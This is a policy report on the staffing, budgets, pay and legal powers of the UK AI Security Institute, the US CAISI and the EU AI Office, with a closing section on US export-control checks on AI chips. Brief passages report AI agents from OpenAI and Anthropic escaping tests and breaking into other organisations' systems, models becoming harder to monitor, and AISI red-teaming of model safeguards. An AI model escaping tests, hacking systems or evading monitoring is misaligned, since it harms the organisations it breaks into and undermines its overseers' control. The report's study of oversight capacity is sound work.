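AISI had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024, when the government announced plans for an office in San Francisco. By March 2026 it had over 100, a net gain of about three a month, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). Its total staff grew from dozens to hundreds in about two years, according to *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's September 2026 announcement that it had hired one of AISI's strategists. AISI may therefore have about as many people in policy, operations and strategy as in technical jobs. The IAEA's safeguards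 department has an even larger share of support staff.

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint. The two figures probably overlap, since £240 million would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year. Another £120 million followed in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not give the number of years it covers. If it covers three years, the institute's yearly budget will rise by about 60%.

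The present budget is at most £660,000 per member of technical staff, and it also covers policy staff, grants and offices. The IAEA's equivalent was about €570,000 per inspector in 2018, which is in the same range after inflation.

AISI, which a Conservative government founded, has kept its funding under Labour since 2024, even though the government scrapped its parent department in the summer of 2026. It has also had three directors. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, succeeded Oliver Ilott, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), and Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, replaced him.

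### Pay, recruitment and departures at AISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises technical jobs at five levels and pays an ordinary civil service salary plus a technical allowance. Its *Expression of Interest*, a notice for researchers who could work on controlling and investigating AI agents, lists the bands that applied in August 2026.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
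|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance lets AISI pay more than the civil service pay scale permits. It adds at least 63% to the base salary at level 3 and almost doubles it at level 7. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, which is worth about £21,600 a year at the top level. The total bands were the same in 2025, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Software Engineer*. Base salaries have risen by between 8% and 12% since then, but AISI cut the allowance by the same number of pounds, so staff who stayed at the same point in their band got a larger pension contribution and no extra pay.

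AISI's top salary is almost the same as the top of the American federal scale. It is £145,000, or about $195,000 at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. A lower pay ceiling therefore cannot explain why the American institute is so much smaller. That institute has money for far fewer posts, and the same salary probably attracts fewer people in the country where most frontier developers are based.

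Applicants for technical jobs at the AI Security Institute (AISI) send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, according to its careers page. AISI can hire people of almost all nationalities and will sponsor visas. Recruits need only a criminal-record check and basic clearance before they start, but the next levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. An engineer who moves from California can start on unclassified work soon after getting an offer, but may have to wait two years for access to secret material. An inspectorate that used intelligence about hidden datacentres would have to allow for that wait when hiring from abroad.

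The careers page listed no open technical jobs in November 2026. It had listed none in March either, so this is weak evidence of a hiring freeze, especially since new funding is coming.

Several of AISI's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist for some years, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that one reason he took his first government job was that coordination is important and under-resourced. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser and began dividing her time between the two jobs (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*).

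Others have left. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders, quit the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* mentions someone who helped set up the institute and is now founding an AI company in San Francisco. The strategist who went to the Cooperative AI Foundation had also stayed about two years. By November 2026, AISI listed Irving as its former chief scientist.

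The press reports only on prominent people, so these cases do not give an attrition rate, but they suggest that for some staff AISI is already a tour of duty, a fixed spell of public service between other jobs. If technical staff typically stayed two years, AISI would need to hire about 50 a year to keep 100.

AISI does not seem to have a standard course like the IAEA's six months of training. It hires people who already have the technical skills and offers them five days off for learning and a yearly stipend. The closest thing the government has to a school is a planned AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester, where the cyber security agency will train government experts in cyber security and AI. A future inspectorate could teach engineers there, but nobody has proposed that the centre teach inspection.

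### What AISI does with a model before release

AISI's evaluators get early access to models under agreements with the major frontier developers. They measure each model's dangerous capabilities, for example how far it can help with a cyber-attack or whether it can copy itself without human help. Other staff try to get past the safeguards that should stop the model from answering dangerous requests. AISI reports the weaknesses to the developer, which decides what to fix. AISI also tests models after release and publishes its testing software, Inspect, so that others can run similar tests.

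By March 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 models. According to CEPA, the evaluators found serious safety gaps in every leading model they tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, they found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that CEPA says would have let users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed in time. CEPA's wording is probably too strong, because someone who gets past a safeguard gets the model's advice but still has to make the weapon. Even so, before the public could use the model, a government team found holes that the developer had missed or not yet closed.

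This work needs large amounts of computing power. AISI has priority access to public supercomputers in a programme worth over £1.5 billion, so it did not have to spend years building its own datacentres.

AISI does all this without legal powers, so it cannot require a developer to hand over a model, delay a release, open its offices or datacentres, or produce the logs of a training run. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), an answer to Parliament, the AI minister described AISI's role as building evidence about risks and informing government decisions, and said that the UK wanted regulators to deal with most AI at the point of use. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers over developers.

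Access therefore depends on each developer's goodwill. AISI was the only body outside the United States to receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). This is a sign of trust in AISI, but it also means that an American company chose which governments got early access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent the minister a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering legal requirements.

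Developers have let AISI in and fixed the problems it found, so supporters of the voluntary system can fairly say that it has worked. A law might lead developers to share only what it required. But the developers who cooperated expected to benefit from free expert testing. A developer that had broken a rule would not have that reason to cooperate, and an inspectorate exists mainly to deal with such developers.

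### The American institute under two administrations

The US AI Safety Institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Under President Biden, leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, resigned after President Trump took office in January 2025, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. Ilott, the director of the UK's institute, then succeeded her as chair of the international network of AI institutes.

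In February 2025, news outlets reported that NIST might dismiss as many as 500 probationary staff, including people at the institute. NIST does not appear to have published how many the institute lost. Cuts to probationary staff affect new organisations most, because most of their staff are still on probation. An AI inspectorate would be most exposed in its first two years, and could lose people it had just paid to train.

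Later in 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an executive order of 29 September 2026. The order adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The centre's leadership changed even faster than its name. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes much of what happened in 2026. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) add some of the dates.

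| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The government hires a director and fires him within days |
| About April | The commerce secretary reportedly invites two White House officials to help run the centre |
| May | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to early testing |
| July | The next director, Chris Fall, resigns after three months |
| August | Congress asks why the centre has stopped publishing its reports |
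| October | News outlets report a plan to move three senior officials to the White House |
| November | The head of NIST is still doubling as acting director |

Under the May agreements, Google, Microsoft and xAI would supply the American evaluators with models whose safeguards are reduced or disabled, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*. Many outside researchers lack this access. It lets the evaluators measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses to help. They concentrate on capabilities that matter for national security.

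CAISI, which has a much smaller budget than AISI, reports that it has carried out more than 40 evaluations. This figure is not comparable with AISI's 30 models, since one model can go through several evaluations and some evaluations take far longer than others. CAISI also stopped publishing its results, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the later evaluations were.

The American centre's budget was $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. That is about one-ninth of AISI's £66 million, which was worth about $89 million at the October exchange rate. The Associated Press put the share at about one-eighth. The extra £120 million that AISI received in October 2026 would fund the American centre for about 16 years at that budget.

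### Proposals to enlarge the American centre

Many American politicians and experts want a larger centre. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said that the people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted an organisation able to recruit them for tours of duty.

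Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill (H.R. 9363) that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have voted for the amendment.

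If the centre spent half its money on staff, at $250,000 a year each with benefits, an annual budget of $10 million would pay for 20 people, $20 million for 40 and $100 million for 200. AISI has over 100 technical staff, so the bill as it stands would leave the American centre well behind. In November 2026 the centre was still receiving $10 million a year. FedScoop's account of the bill mentions no power to compel a developer to do anything.

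The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes avoiding federal hiring rules altogether by having the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research and development centre. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts but are run by private organisations or universities, as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The operator can set salaries outside the civil service scale. According to the proposal, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more.

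The federation says a pilot with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the size of the full laboratory, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to establish after the first announcement. The Commerce Department issued the notice of intent for its existing cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later, in September 2014. Once the contract was awarded, the operator of a new centre would still have to hire and train people.

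The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued such a notice for an AI laboratory. Even if it did, the laboratory's staff would be contractors, so officials with legal authority would still have to lead any inspection, as officials did with contractors at the Votkinsk missile plant. Those officials could work in a small government office and draw on the laboratory for machine-learning engineers.

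In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a broader plan, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want the government to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Their recommendations include building the government's capacity to understand such systems and speeding up the development of technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other. They also want to avoid creating a regulator that is likely to misuse its powers, so they would probably have doubts about a large inspectorate.

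Congress has begun work on the transparency part of their plan. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. If Congress passes it, somebody at Commerce will have to read those reports, notice what is missing and ask questions, and CAISI has the most relevant staff. The work would be much like a bank examiner's, and 20 people would struggle to do it on top of testing models.

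For now, the administration has instead chosen a voluntary accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September. The companies promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Under its charter, the force will reportedly consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, which is close to one of the think tank's recommendations. The force has 120 days to report, so its findings should arrive around February 2027.

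### Closeness to the White House

In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both stories rely on anonymous sources, and they may describe the same arrangement. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

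The case for the move is that a small team inside a standards agency has little influence. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Others told the Associated Press that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre's record under Commerce partly supports them, since it lost two directors in about four months and its budget did not grow. Kratsios had already publicly argued for more resources.

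Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, which also proposed the national laboratory, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such powerful institutions. The critics' best evidence is that the centre stopped publishing reports. According to Reuters, this had happened by August, and the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April. If that is right, White House officials already had a say when the reports stopped.

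That doesn't prove that they ordered the centre not to publish. Fall left in July, and with few staff and only an acting director, the centre may have had nobody to finish or approve the reports. The critics' case would be much stronger if CAISI moved closer to the White House, received more staff and still published nothing.

The British institute is also close to the head of government. It advertises direct lines to the prime minister's office, and its chief technology officer is the prime minister's AI adviser. Yet AISI publishes most of its testing tools and a report on trends in frontier AI. An institute can evidently be close to political leaders and still be open, at least while those leaders want it to publish. AISI's independence has little legal protection either, and the institute is sometimes slow to respond to Parliament. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*,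 complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting.

Independence matters for recruitment too. The case for a national laboratory relies partly on senior researchers who would accept lower pay for interesting work they can publish. A government body that cannot match company salaries loses one of its few advantages if it does not let its scientists publish. Trained evaluators also have to believe that somebody will act on their findings, or they will leave, as many frustrated officials do.

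Congress could protect the centre by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish a summary of every evaluation, without dangerous details, after a fixed delay. Neither measure would stop the president from ignoring the results. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said that nobody yet knew whether his role would include reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Until that is settled, the centre's evaluators cannot be sure who will use their work.

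### Could either institute become an inspectorate?

Neither institute appears to have audited a training run or inspected a datacentre. AISI says it tests models, advises governments and funds research. It also says it has privileged access to how developers build their models, which is the closest either institute comes to auditing a training run. But discussing with a cooperative company how it builds its models is different from checking its logs against its declarations.

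Evaluators already test finished models, which is the last step of an audit. They know how to handle a company's secrets and can tell when a test result looks wrong. Auditing the checkpoints and code as well would take more engineers who have worked on very large training runs. AISI's best-known recruits from OpenAI and DeepMind came from safety research and governance, and it isn't clear how many other AISI staff have run training jobs at that scale.

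The gap is wider for datacentres, because the two institutes currently have little reason to employ electricians, network engineers or customs officers. AISI could still help train them, because its priority access to public supercomputers gives it somewhere to hold practice searches. These would use little of its computing time.

Britain has begun work that is closer to inspection. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the October 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Its investigators will have to reconstruct from logs what an agent did, which is good preparation for auditing a training run. AISI's August notice for specialists in investigating AI agents mentions possible jobs in related government teams, so AISI and the unit may share recruits. The government has not said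 whether the unit will have power to demand records from companies. Without that power, it will need a company's consent even when the company has the most to hide.

The same Budget announced a Data Centre Covenant, a set of tests that strategic datacentres should meet, including tests of their contribution to communities and the economy. The government could use the covenant to ask operators to keep chip inventories and let trainee inspectors practise on site, though nothing suggests that it plans to.

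A good argument for keeping AISI out of enforcement is that developers share unreleased models with it because it helps them, and they might share less with an office that could fine them. A separate inspectorate could borrow AISI's evaluators for a year at a time, as the On-Site Inspection Agency borrowed missile crews. Ten evaluators would be a tenth of AISI's technical staff, so AISI would notice their absence but could manage, and it would need money to replace them. The inspectorate would have to hire its own lawyers, interviewers and datacentre technicians.

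The United States has the opposite problem. It has jurisdiction over most of the largest developers and many of their datacentres, and the Commerce Department already has officers who enforce the controls on AI chips. But CAISI is too small to lend them many engineers, and it could lose three senior people to the White House. Clayton has cited the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as examples for AI. Placing resident examiners in even a handful of companies, as the Federal Reserve does at banks, would take several times CAISI's present staff.

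## The EU AI Office, which received powers before staff

The European Union started with a law, the AI Act, which made the European Commission responsible for enforcing rules on general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks). The Commission enforces them through its AI Office, set up in 2024. No other authority can do so, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Developers have had to obey the rules since August 2025, but until 2 August 2026 the office could only ask for cooperation. On that day it gained legal powers over every company that offers such models in the EU, but it had fewer than 50 people to supervise the most advanced models.

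### What the office can demand

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three main powers that the Commission can use in order of severity. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand technical documents, test reports and other information. If that information is not enough, or if its scientific advisers raise an alert, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. The developer must then give access through an API (the interface that other programs use to reach a model) or other means, including the source code, and the office can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Under Article 93, the Commission can order the developer to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

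The office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it asks for access or orders anything. If the developer offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for developers that withhold information or access. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the 3% limit applies to them too, and the 1% limit belongs to a different part of the Act. The briefing's reading matches the wording of Article 101.

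The Commission can interview company staff during investigations, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report. According to Mondaq, this right and the right to inspect a company's premises come from Article 75a, which covers AI systems. A system is a finished product such as a chatbot, and the model is the component inside it. The office supervises systems whose maker also developed the model, so it could presumably question OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT. It is less clear whether it could use such an interview to investigate how OpenAI trained the underlying model. Articles 91 to 93 give no right to enter a datacentre.

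| Power | Work involved | Staff it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Drafting questions, chasing replies, judging the answers | Lawyers for the letter, engineers for the answers |
| Evaluate a model | Running tests, reading code, trying to get past safeguards | Evaluators and security researchers |
| Order changes or restrict sales | Deciding which safeguard would work, defending the order in court | Engineers and lawyers together |
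| Interview staff or inspect premises (AI systems) | Asking questions and noticing implausible answers | Investigators paired with engineers |
| Fine | Proving the breach and setting the amount | Mainly lawyers, using the engineers' evidence |

Lawyers can therefore start a case without engineers, but they can hardly finish one about safety.

### How many people the office has

The published staff counts look inconsistent, partly because some cover the whole office and others only one of its six units. Unit A3, or AI Safety, handles the most advanced models. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, gave an early count of the whole office in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave another in the autumn of 2025. In June 2026 the Commission answered a parliamentary question about staff,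 and Pisonero Hernández reported the answer in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The remaining figures appeared in the last days before the powers began, in the Associated Press report, in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and on the Croatian news site tportal, which relied on Politico.

| Date | Whole office | AI Safety unit | Source |
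|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | | 36 | Stan |
| 31 July 2026 | "Additional 38" | | ABC News |
| 1 August 2026 | | 37 | tportal |

The figures of 36, 37 and 38 appeared within five days and probably all describe the AI Safety unit. The Associated Press seems to have mistaken the unit for a new team, although the unit had been preparing for enforcement for two years. If the 38 were extra staff, the office would have had about 180 people, and no official figure is close to that. The Commission's "more than 40" is harder to explain. It may include people on secondment or short contracts whom journalists left out, or a few people may have left between June and August.

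Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to the Commission's answer. That means between 20 and 40 technical people, compared with over 100 at AISI.

The office as a whole grew by about three people a month between December 2024 and June 2026, but it repeatedly planned to grow faster. In the autumn of 2025 it wanted to add 35 people by the end of the year, bringing it to about 160. In November 2025 it planned to hire 53 more to take over further enforcement work from national authorities and run a test scheme for companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). By June 2026 it had a little over 140 staff.

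Since 2 December 2026, the office has also shared responsibility with national authorities for enforcing a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### From the notice to the first day at work

The Commission published its latest call for enforcement staff in July 2026, in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). It expected to fill about 40 posts during 2027 if the budget allowed. Recruitment works like this:

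1. Candidates register in the database of the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which handles recruitment for the EU institutions. They also send the AI Office a separate form, which in this case was due by 8 September.
2. The Commission stores the forms and searches them whenever a post becomes vacant.
3. It may invite the best matches to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview, or both. Passing does not guarantee a job offer.
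4. The successful candidate signs a contract for one year, which the Commission can extend to a total of six.

Someone who saw the notice in July 2026 could therefore start about six to 17 months later. That is slow, though the NRC also takes about five months to hire and the IAEA takes at least nine to get a recruit into class. Delays do more harm in AI because candidates have other offers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Transformer that people had taken other jobs while waiting. The call does not describe a training course, so it is unknown how long a recruit needs before working unsupervised.

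Candidates must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and work in Brussels. People interviewed by Transformer said the Commission also informally tries to balance the 27 nationalities, which slows hiring further. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said the pool of European AI experts was very small and that many had moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. A national AI office in a large country might have a milder version of this problem, and one that hired foreigners, as AISI does, could largely avoid it.

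Pay is fixed by grade. Recent job notices offered between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete with those at AI companies. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said rigid pay scales leave the Commission little flexibility to attract people from companies, unlike AISI, which has a technical allowance.

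The one-year contract may put off as many engineers as the pay does. It is a poor substitute for a permanent job, even if the Commission normally renews it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain calls for secure contracts as well as competitive pay, according to tportal.

The call's requirements are sensible. It sets no minimum years of experience for technology specialists, but lawyers need at least two years in fields such as competition or product safety. It seeks evaluators, security researchers, auditors of AI systems, people who know AI chips and training infrastructure, and people who have trained large models. An inspectorate for training runs and datacentres would recruit much the same mix.

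### Vacant posts and departures

The AI Safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole office, ran it during that time. In December 2025 the news service MLex reported that the post would go to Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi (2025)), and he started in January, seven months before the office's powers began. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecoms policy, but he had not previously worked on AI safety.

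Finding a lead scientific adviser took even longer. Applications closed in December 2024, and on 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began, the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling AI systems (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

When the office was a little over 100 days old, Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* against giving the adviser's post to an existing official. They expected that without a well-qualified scientist in charge, the office would struggle to attract others. The Commission eventually chose an outsider as adviser but filled the head of unit's post from within. There is a reasonable case for the internal appointment, since a career official knows how to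 get a decision against a large American company through the Commission. The office still made technical hires during the vacancies, recruiting Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But the unit spent most of its preparation time without the two people who should have decided what its tests would look like and whom to hire for them.

The office has already lost some specialists. Transformer found from their LinkedIn posts that at least two staff moved to AISI in 2025. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined the office in early 2025 and had left by August 2026. These three known departures would be 8% of a unit of 37, but they do not give an attrition rate. The two who moved to AISI chose another public employer, so AI companies' salaries cannot be the whole explanation.

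### Outside help

The office can contract out some of its work. In July 2025 it invited bids for a €9 million contract to monitor the systemic risks of general-purpose models, according to Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The contract is small beside AISI's £66 million a year, but contractors can start without passing an EPSO test or becoming employees in Brussels. The office still needs technical officials who can specify the tests, notice if a contractor has missed something and defend the result when the developer disputes it. Christoph also points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models.

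The office gets free advice from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts with two-year terms. ERA Portal Austria (2026) lists frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing among their fields. The panel can alert the office to a systemic risk, and the office can appoint its members to evaluate a model. The panel resembles UNMOVIC's roster of trained outsiders, except that its experts have other jobs and no common course in inspection. If each expert gave ten working days a year, the panel would supply 600 days, roughly the work of three full-time officials.

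The Commission also has a technical service, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in 2023 to help enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission includes the centre in the AI Board, where national authorities coordinate their work. The centre's staff know how to examine a company's algorithms under a legal mandate, which few AI evaluators have done. They mainly study how platforms rank and recommend content, so they would need help to judge whether a model gives dangerous advice on biology. For cybersecurity, the AI Office can turn to ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model.

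The office has also found ways to work with fewer staff. It trusts companies that signed its code of practice more than those that did not, although a signatory can still break the code. Christoph expects non-signatories such as Meta to receive more requests, and more detailed ones. The office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and complaints, which may reveal things that questionnaires would not.

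### The first requests for information

The office used its powers within three weeks. It sent developers letters titled "Simple request for information" on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August.

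Some of the letters contained questions for leading developers about safety and security, including their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

A few lawyers could handle 30 cases like those in the copyright letters, because an official can check from a desk whether a company has published its summary and can send nearly the same letter to every company that has not. Checking whether a published summary is true would take someone with access to the training data.

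The safety letters require far more of the staff who read the replies. If a developer answers that an outside firm tested its model for a month and found no serious problem, an engineer has to decide whether a month was enough, whether the firm had the right access, and whether it tested the same model that the developer later released. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported on 9 November, 11 weeks after the letters went out, that the office was still analysing the answers. That isn't unreasonable for a first round.

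By then the office was also dealing with the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it sent both companies more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

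Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. More officials in Brussels would not solve this, because somebody would have to search a company's own logs to find an unreported incident. The office would need both the legal right to see those logs and engineers who could read them.

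It is also unclear whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, which happened during tests, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts therefore think the Act does not apply, while a Commission official argued that it could if an escaped model affected the EU market. If the experts are right, the office may have no say while a developer trains and tests a model, which is when an inspector would most want to be there.

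As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, a finding against a developer or a fine under these rules. Virkkunen said that formal investigations were still possible.

### How large should the office be?

Voss wanted more than 200 people in the AI Safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit by the end of 2025. By his count, only about 30 people in the whole office worked on implementing the Act in December 2024, while the British institute, which had no law to implement, had over 150. Virkkunen had promised 200 staff to enforce the Digital Services Act, and Voss thought AI deserved as many. He argued that the office needed experts on every systemic risk, the market and the law who could keep pace with the technology. He based his figure on the size of other teams rather than on an estimate of the work.

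A more recent and more modest target is 160 people by 2030. Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least that many for supervising general-purpose models, according to Christoph. In September, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reported that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked for the same number in an open letter. AI Founders itself argues that 36 officials can only react to complaints, and that routine checks would become possible once the team reached about half the target.

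However, only a few companies make the most dangerous models. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, said regulators should concentrate on those developers and act early, because the first three to six months would set the tone for years. If the unit's 37 staff oversaw ten developers, there would be nearly four people for each, more than the two resident inspectors at an American nuclear plant. But the unit also has to develop its own tests as it goes, while a nuclear plant changes little from year to year.

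The AI Safety unit would need a net gain of nearly 30 people a year to grow from 37 to 160 by the end of 2030. The 40 posts the Commission plans for 2027 would cover one year of that growth only if most went to the unit, but they must also supply the compliance unit and include lawyers and paralegals.

In November 2026 three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, sent an open letter to the EU's heads of government. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the Act's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as the compute used in training. The specialists in AI chips and auditing whom the office is recruiting for 2027 could begin by requesting a developer's training records and checking whether the declared chips and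 dates produce the declared total compute. To count the chips in the building, they would need a right of entry that the Act does not clearly give them.

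## Checking where AI chips are: export-control officers and trial datacentre visits

American officials already make visits that resemble datacentre inspections. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posts export control officers at embassies and consulates to check that foreign buyers have the goods and use them as promised. The officers have no right to enter a foreign company's building, but a buyer who turns them away may lose access to American technology.

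### How an end-use check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls such a visit an end-use check. Officers make pre-licence checks before goods ship, to find out whether the buyer is reliable, and post-shipment verifications afterwards. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year to September 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

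BIS first chooses which sales to check. It can check only a small share, since it processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and many exports need no licence. Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that the overwhelming majority of checks in 2023 concerned goods that might reach Russia or Iran through third countries, or exports that might support China's military or human rights abuses in China. Because BIS picks suspicious cases, the share of checks that fail is a poor guide to how ordinary buyers behave.

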